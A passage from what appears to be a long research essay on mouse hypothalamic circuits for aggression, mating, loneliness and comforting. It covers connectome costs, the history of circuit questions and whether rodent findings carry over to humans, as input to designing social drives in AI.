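Most of the numbers in x faded quickly when input stopped, but one had a time constant of more than 100 seconds. A time constant of 100 seconds leaves 55% of the activity after a minute, while one of five seconds leaves almost none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the slow number averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed a rival, 0.66 while he mounted him to show dominance, and 0.82 during attacks. It also faded more slowly in more aggressive mice. Like a dimmer switch that stays where you leave it, the activity can rest at any point along a line, so mathematicians call this pattern a line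 attractor.

The equations alone couldn't show that these neurons produce the slow activity, since the neurons might be receiving it from another region. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this by stimulating individual cells. The method requires a mouse to keep its head still, which prevents it from fighting, so the mice watched other mice fight. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow activity were the same whether a mouse fought or watched.

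The researchers then showed that the region can hold the state itself. They stimulated five of these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses. Activity rose with each pulse, didn't fully fade in between, and levelled off after the third. When they instead stimulated five neurons linked to one of the faster numbers, activity faded after every pulse.

They then stimulated one cell at a time and estimated that about 36% of pairs of slow neurons influenced each other. A simulated network with this many connections reproduced the slow fading only if each signal between cells lasted about 20 seconds. Ordinary synaptic signals, which last a tenth of a second, didn't reproduce it. Neuropeptides could carry signals this slow, and the group has separate evidence that the line attractor depends on oxytocin or vasopressin receptors.

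These equations describe how an aggressive state builds up and fades, but not how a mouse decides that another mouse is a rival or whether attacking him is rewarding. Researchers also don't know which genetic subtype the slow neurons belong to, and stimulating those neurons caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice. An engineer can program a slowly fading mood into an AI with a line of code, so even level 4 may not change a design in this case.

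### Mating

Line attractors don't underlie every social drive. Nair and colleagues found none in the preoptic area of mating males. But *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports one in the ventromedial hypothalamus of females that appeared and disappeared with the reproductive cycle.

In males, the best account comes from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, which also led the line-attractor work. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) stimulated a group of inhibitory neurons in the preoptic area. Stimulating them made a lone male sing. If he then touched something, he mounted it, whether it was a female, another male, a toy mouse or a ball. He didn't need to see it, but numbing his face stopped the mounting.

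To find out where the brain combines sexual drive with touch, the researchers held males' heads still and used a robotic arm to bring objects up to their faces. They recorded 2,300 neurons in nine regions under three conditions: stimulation alone, touch alone and both together. In a small part of the thalamus (a relay region next to the hypothalamus), about 40% of neurons were most active when drive and touch came together, against 5–15% elsewhere. They measured the effect with an index equivalent to

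index = 100 × (both ÷ (drive alone + touch alone) − 1)

If a neuron fires four extra times a second for drive alone, six for touch alone and 20 for both together, its index is 100, because the combined response is twice the sum of the separate ones. About 70% of the combining neurons had an index above zero.

Inhibitory neurons can have this effect because drive signals quieten a second set of inhibitory neurons in the thalamus, which normally inhibit the combining cells. Touch signals from the face reach the combining cells through the brainstem and excite them. When the researchers silenced these cells, males still sang to females and investigated them, but only one in seven mounted, whereas every control male did. Stimulating the cells 10 or 20 times a second as a male approached a female made mounting more likely, but stimulating them one or five times a second did not. Stimulation never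 made a male mount an object, so its effect seems to depend on an existing sexual drive.

This is useful evidence for Byrnes's theory. His proposed circuit for compassion also needs one signal, such as "this is a friend", to change the effect of another, such as "this hurts". The mating circuit shows that a mouse's brain can combine an internal state with a crude sensory signal in roughly this way. But the mating circuit's output triggers an action, and Salay and colleagues didn't test whether it also acts as a reward. Their main recordings compared drive and touch only as on or off, so they aren't enough to write an equation for the levels in between.

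### Play, tickling and comforting

Researchers know less about play. In 2023 Michael Brecht's laboratory in Berlin reported that neurons in the periaqueductal grey, part of the midbrain, respond when rats play and when people tickle them. Blocking the region reduced both play and the rats' response to tickling. This shows that the region contributes to both, but not which cell types are involved or what they compute.

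Comforting is much closer to what Byrnes wants to explain. In 2021 Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that mice groom companions that have just been stressed, and that a group of inhibitory neurons in the medial amygdala promotes this through its connections to the medial preoptic area. This is a good start, but in the example of Anna and Ben it would mostly explain the end, where Anna opens the car door. It doesn't show whether the mouse finds its companion's distress unpleasant, whether the neurons that predict its own pain are involved, or whether those neurons stop learning at that moment. The experiments in which rats freed trapped companions don't show these things either.

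The table places each circuit on the four-level scale.

| Circuit | Cells identified | Shown to be causal | Inputs and outputs traced | Written as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for company | yes, two groups | isolation neurons fully, reunion neurons in one of two tests | yes | no |
| Parenting | yes, many groups | yes for the main groups | mostly | no |
| Aggression | broad group, subtype unknown | yes | partly | partly: how the state builds and fades |
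| Male mating | yes | yes | yes | partly: how drive and touch combine |
| Play and tickling (rats) | region only | region only | little | no |
| Comforting | yes | yes | one main output | no |

### A wiring map of the hypothalamus alone

A wiring map wouldn't fill the last column by itself, but a map of the hypothalamus alone could guide the next experiments at a much lower cost than a whole-brain map. The hypothalamus makes up roughly 2.5% of a mouse's brain, though the exact share depends on where anatomists draw its borders. That gives

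500 mm³ × 0.025 = 12.5 mm³

The Wellcome Trust estimates that imaging the whole mouse brain would take 100 microscope-years and cost $200–300 million. Imaging the hypothalamus would take 2.5% of that, or 2.5 microscope-years and $5–7.5 million. Five microscopes could image it in six months.

The cost of proofreading is harder to estimate. If the hypothalamus took 2.5% of the whole-brain figure with PATHFINDER ($90–260 million), it would cost about $2–6.5 million. Counting neurons gives a higher estimate. If the hypothalamus had 2.5% of the mouse's 70 million neurons, proofreading those 1.75 million neurons at $1,000 each would cost $1.75 billion, or $22 million after the same 80-fold saving. That neuron count is probably too high, because more than half of a mouse's neurons are tightly packed into the cerebellum.

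The total is therefore between $7 million and $30 million, plus the cost of setting up the facility. Hormones change these circuits so much that researchers would want at least a mother, a father, a virgin female and a virgin male. That brings the cost to about $30–120 million.

Mapping the mouse hypothalamus looks feasible well before 2036. The pilot that Marblestone and Payne plan for their first year covers ten cubic millimetres, almost the volume of the hypothalamus. The National Institutes of Health's target for 2028 is a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or about 17 cubic millimetres.

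But the map would cut off the fibres that reach the isolation neurons from the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, and miss the cells in the thalamus that combine drive and touch in mating. Researchers could use viruses to trace the most interesting fibres in other animals, or include neighbouring regions in the map. Doubling the volume would roughly double the cost.

### What slows the work

Neuropeptides are a problem for any plan that relies on wiring maps. A map of a virgin female mouse's preoptic area could include every synapse and still not show that some cells will start responding to oxytocin once she becomes a mother. The aggression results suggest that slow chemical signals are also part of the computation.

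Another difficulty is the number of cell types, which Logeman and colleagues put at more than 70 in the preoptic area alone. The important circuits found so far involve pairs of cell groups that act against each other, such as isolation and reunion neurons, and 70 types can form 2,415 pairs. A wiring map would rule out many of them. In other regions, researchers can't even separate the groups by location. Korotkova (2026), in *Balancing acts*, describes the lateral hypothalamus, which affects feeding, anxiety and social behaviour, as a mixture of cell groups, so researchers need a genetic marker for each group to stimulate it alone.

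Every finding also needs follow-up experiments in the other sex and in different hormonal states. Dulac's team studied loneliness only in females, and Anderson's studied the mating gate only in males. Their results may not carry over. Rockefeller University's *This brain circuit drives the urge to mate*, for example, describes a circuit that makes female mice seek males but makes males less interested in mating.

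The tools limit what these experiments can show. In *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2018), the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross said that current methods switch whole groups of cells on or off, "essentially breaking the circuit". He wanted tools that turn connections up or down slightly while the circuit keeps working. Researchers need such tools to develop equations, because the equations have to predict the effects of small changes. Testing several rates of stimulation, as Salay and colleagues did, is a step in that direction.

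Even good data can be hard to interpret. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* describes experiments that combined a wiring map of the fruit fly's brain with stimulation and recording of the cells suspected of keeping a fly aggressive. The flies stayed aggressive for minutes, but the suspected cells didn't stay active, so researchers still don't know what maintains the state.

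### What specialists expect to finish

A grant description is a useful guide to what specialists consider achievable, although it's also written to win money. INSTINCT is a European Research Council project led by specialists in mouse circuits and human genetics. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, gives four aims:

- find new genetic causes of disordered innate behaviour in people with extreme hunger, or with anxiety, aggression or autism from childhood, and breed mice with the same mutations
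- combine human brain scans with recordings from mice to find the neural basis of these disorders
- test how smell, stress and other external stimuli affect the brain and behaviour
- study how changes in the strength of synapses alter behaviour, and build computational models of innate behaviour

The last aim is level 4. The project comes from the council's 2025 call, and grants of this kind run for up to six years, so it should finish around 2032. That suggests specialists think some useful equations are possible within the ten-year limit. But their main targets are eating, anxiety and aggression. Compassion and the wish for approval don't appear in the description. Gross also expected computational models to follow once researchers had worked out the cell types and connections. Eight years later, laboratories have made great progress on the cells but have partial equations for only a few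 circuits.

By 2036, neuroscientists will probably have an equation for loneliness that predicts the results of new experiments. They already know the main cells and can control how long a mouse spends alone, and the behaviour is easy to measure. They will probably also have equations for how mating drive combines with touch. An equation for comforting has perhaps an even chance, because researchers have a group of cells to start from but haven't yet shown what makes helping rewarding. A full account of how the mouse hypothalamus turns another animal's feelings into a reward is much less likely, perhaps one chance in five, because it would also require progress on the amygdala and cortex. That chance would rise if a laboratory recorded the neurons that predict a mouse's own pain while the mouse watched a companion in distress. This experiment needs no new technology or wiring map.

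## How long circuit questions have taken to answer

The estimate of even odds for an equation for comforting by 2036 depends on how fast neuroscientists answer such questions. The table shows how long six well-known questions took to answer. Each interval starts when researchers asked the question precisely enough for an experiment to settle it, and ends with the experiment that convinced most specialists of the basic answer. Some of these dates are debatable.

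| Question | Posed | Decisive experiment | Years | Main cause of delay | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hypothalamic cells make an animal eat? | 1951 | 2011 | 60 | missing tool | whether the neighbouring fullness cells must also be silent |
| Which hypothalamic cells make it attack? | 1928 | 2011 | 83 | missing tool | what the cells compute |
| How does the retina detect the direction of movement? | 1965 | 2011 | 46 | missing map | how one cell type becomes selective |
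| Does a ring of neurons track which way an animal faces? | 1995 | 2017, in flies | 22 | missing tool, unsuitable animal | whether mammals do it the same way |
| Do dopamine neurons report reward-prediction errors? | 1997 | 2013 | 16 | missing tool | whether another theory fits better |
| How does the worm's wiring produce its behaviour? | 1986 | none yet | 40 so far | missing recordings and theory | most of the answer |

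### Hunger and aggression

In 1950 Bal Anand was at Yale, trying to make rats overeat by destroying small parts of the hypothalamus, when some of the rats stopped eating altogether. As Anand (1980) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic*, he and John Brobeck then found that destroying a tiny area on both sides of the lateral hypothalamus made rats starve, but damage half a millimetre away had no effect. In 1951 they named the area the feeding centre.

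A lesion kills every type of cell in one place and cuts any fibres passing through, so lesions couldn't show which cells produced hunger. *The rise, fall, and resurrection of the ventromedial hypothalamus* describes a long dispute over whether lesions of the neighbouring "satiety centre" caused overeating only if they spread into nearby tissue. Andermann and Lowell (2017), in *Towards a Wiring-Diagram Understanding of Appetite Control*, blame the delay on neurons with different jobs being mixed together.

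In the late 1990s researchers found a molecule, agouti-related protein (AgRP), that only one group of neurons in the brain makes. This let them target those cells alone. Cansell, Denis and colleagues (2012), in *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, review the experiments that followed. In 2005 several laboratories killed AgRP neurons in adult mice, and the mice stopped eating, although mice that lost the cells as newborns adapted. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reported that switching on just 800 of these neurons with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes.

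Four years later, recordings showed that AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite. This made it unclear how the neurons could drive eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour and gave the mice food only after the stimulation stopped. The mice ate almost as much as they would after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The signal seems to build up elsewhere in the brain and persist after the AgRP neurons stop firing. Thirst neurons didn't work this way, so researchers can't assume that all drives work the same way.

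Researchers have since proposed how hunger makes food more rewarding. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, AgRP neurons increased the dopamine response to food by releasing a neuropeptide that inhibits cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus. Researchers still disagree about the basic account of how AgRP neurons cause eating. Cansell and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice ate when researchers stimulated AgRP neurons and the neighbouring fullness neurons together. But *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia* cites newer work by De Solis and colleagues in which mice ate only if the fullness neurons were silent. An engineer copying the hunger drive would need to know whether AgRP activity is enough or the fullness neurons must also be silent.

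The aggression question is older. In the 1920s Philip Bard cut through cats' brains at different levels and found that the cats showed rage only if the hypothalamus was still connected to the regions below it. Walter Hess, working at about the same time, asked how to interpret the behaviour he produced by stimulating the brain electrically. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* (Falkner and Lin, 2014) explains why electrical stimulation couldn't answer the question. Current excites passing fibres as well as nearby cells, and the relevant part of a mouse's ventromedial hypothalamus is only about 0.7 millimetres long. Stimulating it electrically made mice defensive and could interrupt a fight.

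*Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011) reported that optogenetic stimulation made male mice attack other males, females and inanimate objects, after electrical stimulation had failed to provoke attacks. Three years later, Caltech announced that Hyosang Lee, David Anderson and colleagues had genetically identified the cells involved.

Hess's question remains partly open. A stimulated mouse that is alone doesn't bite the air, so the cells probably don't just trigger attack movements. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa et al., 2017) describes males that learned to poke their noses into a hole to reach a weaker rival. Weak stimulation made them poke sooner. Silencing the cells reduced poking for a fight but not for water, which suggests the cells contribute to the motive for fighting. But many of the cells respond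 to a rival's smell and become more active during the attack, and their responses change with experience.

Lack of interest in female aggression delayed one part of the answer, as most laboratories studied fights between males. In 2014, stimulating the genetically identified cells in females produced mounting but no attacks. Researchers did not show until 2017 that these cells can drive female aggression too.

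### Direction and heading

Some cells in a rabbit's retina respond to movement in one direction but hardly at all to movement the other way. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed that inhibition cancels the response to movement in the opposite direction. Researchers could already record from these cells, but they couldn't see which neurons supplied the inhibition.

Researchers eventually found that direction selectivity in the retina comes from starburst amacrine cells, whose branches spread outward from the centre. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* describes the main evidence, which is that animals without these cells can't follow a moving scene with their eyes, and that each branch responds most strongly to movement from the centre of the cell towards the tip. By 2011 Kevin Briggman and colleagues had used electron microscopy to map the cells' connections. *The mysterious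 middlemen making your vision pop* explains that the branches connect in a pattern that inhibits responses to movement in the wrong direction.

Specialists still disagree about what makes each branch selective. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* lists four kinds of explanation, depending on whether the cause is excitation or inhibition, and whether it lies in the cell itself or in its connections. More than one mechanism may be at work. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, removed the branches' preference for one direction and found that the cells they connect to still detected direction, because the timing of excitation and inhibition was enough. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction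 selectivity*, found that part of the circuit needs an additional source of inhibition only when the background is noisy, so a laboratory that tested only plain backgrounds would have concluded that this inhibition was unnecessary.

In the heading case, the theory came first. Rats have neurons that each fire when the animal faces a particular way. In the mid-1990s, theorists proposed that these neurons behave as if wired in a ring. In their model, neighbouring cells excite one another and distant cells inhibit one another, so a single bump of activity forms and moves around the ring as the animal turns. The idea was hard to test in rats because the cells sit deep in the brain and aren't physically arranged in a ring.

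In flies, the neurons that track heading are arranged in a ring. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched a bump of neural activity move around this doughnut-shaped region as a fly walked in place. Two years later Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, and the original one disappeared, as ring attractor theory predicts. Researchers have since mapped the connections. This is probably the best example of a theory, a wiring map and an experiment agreeing about an internal state, though researchers still don't know how closely the mammalian system resembles the fly's.

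### The dispute over dopamine

In 1997 the evidence that dopamine neurons signal reward-prediction errors was mostly correlational. A stronger test uses an effect called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts sugar, it learns little about a light added later, because the sugar is no surprise. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues created an artificial surprise by stimulating dopamine neurons as the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue.

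That experiment showed that dopamine can cause learning, but it didn't rule out other theories. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps the brain look back from a reward to find what caused it. They gave mice sugar at random times. Under the prediction-error theory, the dopamine response should stay the same or shrink as mice come to expect some sugar, but the response grew. In 2023 Luke Coddington, Joshua Dudman and colleagues argued that dopamine controls how fast mice learn and isn't the error they learn from.

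A Harvard group defended the older theory in 2025. The researchers taught mice that a smell predicted a reward, then added extra rewards. The dopamine response to the smell weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a separate cue preceded them. A prediction-error model could explain both results if it properly represented the time between trials, but Jeong's model could not.

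The formula for inferring an animal's rewards from its dopamine assumes that the dopamine signal is a prediction error. If one of the newer theories is right, the formula would give the wrong rewards.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring map

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses. Researchers had already begun to answer narrow questions about the worm. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used parts of the map, and a laser that kills single cells, to work out which neurons make a worm move away from a gentle touch.

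The whole worm has been much harder. The map doesn't show whether most connections excite or inhibit, or how strongly. Recording from much of the worm's brain at once became practical only in the 2010s. Interest was also limited, since many worm laboratories were working on genes, development and ageing. A volunteer project called OpenWorm took on the full simulation in 2011.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring map predicts activity. They stimulated neurons one at a time, recorded the responses of other neurons in the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from the map's predictions, partly because neurons also signal with neuropeptides. Current models can make a simulated worm crawl towards food, but they leave out much of this signalling and reproduce only a small part of what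 a worm does.

### The range, the median and the missing questions

The five answered questions took 16 to 83 years to answer, with a median of 46. The median would be 37 if the direction-selectivity question were counted as answered in 2002, when researchers showed that starburst branches respond to direction.

Unanswered questions have no end date, so they are usually left out of lists like this, which makes science look faster than it is. Suppose researchers posed ten questions in 1965 and had answered three by 2026, after 20, 40 and 60 years. The median for the answered questions is 40 years, but the median for all ten is more than 61, because most are still open. The question of the worm's behaviour is also still open. Including it puts the median of the six questions between 43 years, if it were answered today, and 53, if the answer takes more than another 20 years.

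There is also a bias in the other direction, toward questions that took a long time to answer. Old, difficult questions become famous, while histories of the field rarely mention questions that researchers answered quickly, such as the one about the worm's response to touch. Six hand-picked cases can't give a reliable average for circuit questions.

### Whether optogenetics made research faster

Researchers first used light to control mammalian neurons in a dish in 2005. According to *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain*, researchers first used the method to control a rodent's behaviour when they woke sleeping mice by stimulating one group of hypothalamic neurons.

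One way to test for a speed-up is to add up the years each question stayed open. Before 2005, the six questions were open for a combined 208 years, with no decisive answers. Since then, they have been open for a combined 59 years, with five decisive answers, or about one for every 12 years a question was open. Follow-up questions have been answered faster still. Explaining how silent hunger neurons drive eating took one year, testing the fly's ring took two, and showing that the aggression cells also work in females took three.

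These figures exaggerate the effect. Specialists now expect an optogenetic experiment before they call a behavioural question settled, so by their standard an answer could hardly have come before optogenetics existed. By the standards of 1951, Anand and Brobeck answered their question within about a year. The follow-up questions are also smaller, and the list omits any question posed in 2015 that will take 30 years to answer.

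New tools besides optogenetics mattered too. Automated electron microscopy made the retinal map possible, and the fly experiments depended on a way to image neurons in a walking fly. The five answers came 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 years after their crucial tools appeared. Choosing the crucial tool is easy in hindsight, but these intervals suggest that most of the delay was spent waiting for a method.

The tools for studying comforting in mice already exist, so timelines that start in 1928 or 1951 would be a poor guide to how long this question will take. But the seven-year figure is too optimistic, because it measures how long researchers took to show which cells cause hunger and aggression. They have already identified such cells for comforting, but they still need to work out what the circuit computes. They have come closest to doing this for heading and direction selectivity, where they had a simple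 theory to test and a detailed wiring map. Comforting has neither yet, although Byrnes has proposed a theory.

When The Transmitter asked neuroscientists about their priorities for the next ten years, Drew Robson pointed out that large-scale recording from circuits is only about a decade old. That is a fair reason to expect faster progress than the table suggests, but there hasn't been enough time to measure whether progress has sped up.

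### What neuroscientists predicted

Adolphs (2015), in *The unsolved problems of neuroscience*, sorted 23 questions by when researchers might answer them. He listed four as solved or nearly solved, eight as solvable within 50 years, five as solvable at some unknown date and three as perhaps unsolvable. The other three were broader questions, such as what counts as an explanation of how the brain works. He placed "How do circuits of neurons compute?" among the questions solvable by 2065, "How does the mouse brain compute?" among those with no date, and the same question about humans among those that may never be answered.

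His forecasts about maps have done well, but he also expected researchers to be able to image every cell in a live brain of 100,000 neurons at millisecond resolution, soon if not already, and they still can't. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* disputes the standard view that synapses store memories, and so calls him optimistic for expecting an explanation of learning and memory within 50 years. In *What are the Unsolved Problems of Neuroscience?*, Neuroskeptic objects to the idea of a complete mouse or human connectome because every brain is wired differently and keeps changing.

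| Forecast or target | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adolphs: wiring map of a small nervous system, solved or soon | done for the worm and for an adult fly |
| Adolphs: mouse wiring map by 2065 | one cubic millimetre done, with plans for a whole brain in the 2030s |
| BRAIN Initiative: identify the brain's cell types | mouse atlas with about 5,300 groups of cells, and a first draft for humans |
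| BRAIN Initiative: explain how circuit activity produces thought and behaviour | partial answers for a few circuits |
| Human Brain Project: simulate a human brain within ten years | not done |

The US government began the BRAIN Initiative in 2013. According to *The BRAIN Initiative*, its planners wanted technology to map circuits and measure their activity, and then an understanding of how the circuits and their activity produce human abilities. The programme has delivered much of the technology, but *Inventing the Future* (2025), the NIH BRAIN Initiative's plan for the following decade, still calls a deep understanding of the human brain "one of the greatest challenges of our generation".

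Henry Markram, the founder of the Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed artificial human brain in ten years, and the European Union backed the project in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter in 2014, partly because they thought the simulation was premature. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced useful brain atlases, specialised computers and models that may help surgeons treat epilepsy, but no simulated human brain. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a later roadmap, lists realistic whole-brain models of complex functions as a medium-term goal and explaining intelligence as a long-term one.

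Both programmes were better at producing maps and tools than explanations. In The Transmitter's survey, Giorgio Gilestro of Imperial College London argued that unrealistic targets take money away from simple basic research, which he thinks has the best record of success.

In its new plan, the NIH promises "fundamental principles of brain function" that will inform AI within ten years, but doesn't say what would count as one. Its programme for neuroscience and AI allows two years for exploration, three for refining the best ideas and five for scaling them up, mainly for health. Its main promises don't mention social drives. A more useful target would be an equation that predicts how much company a mouse will seek after two days alone, because anyone could check in 2036 whether researchers had found it.

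## Whether findings in rodents hold for monkeys and humans

Most experiments on social circuits have used mice, but the motives that matter for alignment, such as compassion and the wish for approval, are human. The ancestors of mice and humans separated roughly 90 million years ago. Many neuroscientists don't see this gap as a serious problem. CORDIS's *Decoding the hard-wired brain*, on the INSTINCT project, for example, describes innate behaviours as "conserved across mammalian species", meaning that evolution has kept them.

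### What "conserved" can mean

A circuit can stay the same in at least four ways, and each one needs its own test.

| What stays the same | How researchers test it | What they know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types | compare which genes are active in each cell | a good deal, from tissue donated after death |
| Wiring | trace the connections between cells | very little at the level of single cells |
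| Function (what the cells compute) | record the cells while changing their inputs | almost nothing for the hypothalamus |
| Role in behaviour | damage or stimulate the cells, or study people with mutations | a lot about hunger, much less about social drives |

The mouse's loneliness circuit might keep a running total of time without touch, and it makes the mouse seek company. Another species could have the same cells but use them to track something else.

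Neurons that match across species in one respect may differ in others. Mice and macaques both have neurons that make corticotropin-releasing hormone, which starts the body's stress response. But *From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025) describes an inhibitory group of these neurons found only in mice and an excitatory group found only in macaques. A researcher who matched the cells by their hormone alone could mistake inhibitory neurons for excitatory ones, or the reverse.

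### The atlas of the human hypothalamus

The best evidence on human cell types comes from Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*. They took frozen tissue from eight donors, added published data from three more, and measured which genes were active in 433,369 cells. They sorted the 166,475 neurons among these into 413 groups.

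They then compared the human neurons with 219,030 mouse neurons in 320 groups. The mouse data came from an earlier atlas, *HypoMap*. The researchers kept only the genes that both species share. Software turned each neuron's gene activity into a short list of numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists within each group. They measured the similarity between a human group h and a mouse group m with the correlation

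r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

where h̄ and m̄ are the averages of the two lists. If r is close to 1, the two groups have very similar patterns of gene activity.

Tadross and colleagues found no mouse match for 131 of the 413 human groups (32%) and no human match for 70 of the 320 mouse groups (22%). This is partly because the two atlases cover slightly different tissue. But in one set of neurons that both atlases sampled well, 30 of 91 human groups (33%) had no match. Some of these were in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, where human neurons seem to be more varied.

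Kisspeptin neurons, which help control reproduction, exist in both mice and humans but matched poorly. One of the three groups of human fullness neurons also matched poorly. Even good matches could differ in important ways. In humans, the main group of fullness neurons has receptors for both leptin, a hormone from body fat, and GLP-1, the hormone that the weight-loss drug semaglutide imitates. In mice, the two receptors are on separate groups of fullness neurons.

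One difference between mice and humans involves oxytocin and vasopressin, the hormones most closely linked to social bonds. A group of human neurons that probably releases vasopressin also expresses the oxytocin gene and two other marker genes. In mice, these markers appear in different cells.

The 32% figure could be too low. The comparison left out genes that only one species has, and software that lines up cells from different samples can remove real differences between species. The figure could also be too high, because rare human cell groups are easy to miss or merge. The atlas has only 373 of the main human hunger neurons, compared with 5,244 in the mouse data. Eleven donors are also too few to compare men and women usefully, which matters because many of the mouse's social circuits differ between the sexes.

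Littleton and colleagues also review an atlas of 465,632 cells from eight male macaques. The macaques' hunger neurons and some of their vasopressin neurons match those of mice. Neither atlas shows how the neurons connect. In mice, researchers have used modified viruses to identify 14 types of neuron that send signals to the hunger neurons. The method requires genetically altered living animals, so nobody can use it in people.

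### Evidence from patients

The evidence that rodent findings hold in humans is strongest for hunger. Mutations that disable the leptin pathway in the hypothalamus cause severe obesity in people, mice and many other vertebrates. Tadross and colleagues also checked 426 genes that their atlas linked to body weight in data from 419,692 people, and found that rare, damaging variants of six were associated with a difference in weight. So the circuit's role in behaviour has been conserved across species, even though some of its receptors are on different cells.

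Social drives may differ more between species than hunger does. Leptin signals the level of fat stores to the brain in both mice and people, but a social drive depends on detecting other animals, which species do in different ways.

The most relevant genetic evidence on social drives comes from Yong Xu and Sadaf Farooqi, two leaders of INSTINCT. According to CORDIS, they found causes of anxiety, aggression, reduced sociability and postpartum depression by giving mice the mutations found in patients. In 2024 they and their colleagues described boys who lacked the gene TRPC5 and had obesity, anxiety and autism. Women missing one copy had severe postpartum depression. Male mice with a damaging human version of the gene had problems similar to the boys', and mother mice with it took poor care of their pups. Boosting the gene in the mice's oxytocin neurons reversed the obesity and the mothers'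 depression-like behaviour.

This is good evidence that oxytocin neurons affect maternal behaviour in both species, but there were very few patients, and the gene is active in other parts of the brain. Because the mutation disturbs appetite, mood and social behaviour together, its effects can't show how the brain computes a social reward.

Brain damage is harder to interpret. In 1969 Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman who overate and attacked people after a tumour destroyed her ventromedial hypothalamus. In mice, silencing the cells that drive aggression in this region stops attacks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tumour destroyed every kind of cell there, including any that normally restrain aggression.

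Surgeons have also treated extreme aggression by implanting electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus. In 2023 Flavia Gouveia and colleagues pooled past cases from several hospitals and reported that about 90% of the patients improved. The study had no comparison group, and the surgeons did not target the region where researchers found aggression cells in mice. The results suggest that the human hypothalamus influences aggression, but they don't show that people have the same circuit as mice.

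### Evidence from monkeys

Researchers can do more direct experiments on monkeys. In 1969 Bryan Robinson and colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus of a subordinate male macaque, who attacked the dominant male and eventually took his rank. In 1978 Hans-Peter Lipp and Robert Hunsperger produced threats, attacks and flight in marmosets by stimulating the ventromedial hypothalamus. Both experiments used electric current, so they don't show which cells were responsible.

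The best primate evidence is on parenting. In 2022 Kazutaka Shinozuka, Kumi Kuroda and colleagues studied marmoset families, in which older siblings help carry the infants. Neurons with the calcitonin receptor in the medial preoptic area became active during infant care, as they do in mice. When the researchers destroyed neurons in that small area, the siblings carried and tolerated infants less, but their other social behaviour seemed normal.

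That study found the same kind of cell in the same place in both species, with a similar role in behaviour. But the lesions also killed neighbouring neurons, and the experiment didn't test whether the cells compute the same thing in both.

Hormone studies also suggest some similarity across species. According to *Individual differences in social attachment*, giving oxytocin to rodents, sheep and primates makes them more responsive to infants. Marmosets given oxytocin start huddling with a potential partner, and drugs that block its receptor make them less affectionate. But results with oxytocin haven't always carried over to people. In a 2021 study, Linmarie Sikich and colleagues gave 290 autistic children and teenagers an oxytocin or placebo nasal spray for 24 weeks, and oxytocin did not improve their social functioning.

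*Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior* (Chang, Brent and colleagues, 2014) mainly argues that evolution often builds social behaviour by reusing older mechanisms. They think the parts specialised for social behaviour are mostly near the inputs, while much of the machinery near the outputs also serves nonsocial behaviour. Rodents detect many social signals by smell, for example, while primates have brain cells that respond to faces. Macaques will choose to look at a picture of a dominant male and then quickly look away, much as a rat cautiously investigates the smell of a cat.

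If that is right, engineers can rely more on the general rule a mouse circuit follows than on the stimuli that trigger it. A lonely mouse needs touch, but a person can feel better after a phone call and still feel lonely on a crowded train. An engineer might reasonably copy the rule that the need for company grows during isolation, but would need other evidence about what counts as company for people.

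### Why brain scanners miss these circuits

Functional magnetic resonance imaging can't fill this gap. Gross told Cashin-Garbutt in an interview that the human research literature hardly mentions the hypothalamus and behaviour, and that the region is too small to see easily in a scanner.

An ordinary scan divides the brain into blocks about 3 millimetres wide, or 27 cubic millimetres in volume. One well-known cell group in the human preoptic area occupies about 0.1 cubic millimetres, or 1/270 of a block. The most powerful scanners in regular use can reduce the blocks to about one cubic millimetre, which is still ten times the volume of the cell group.

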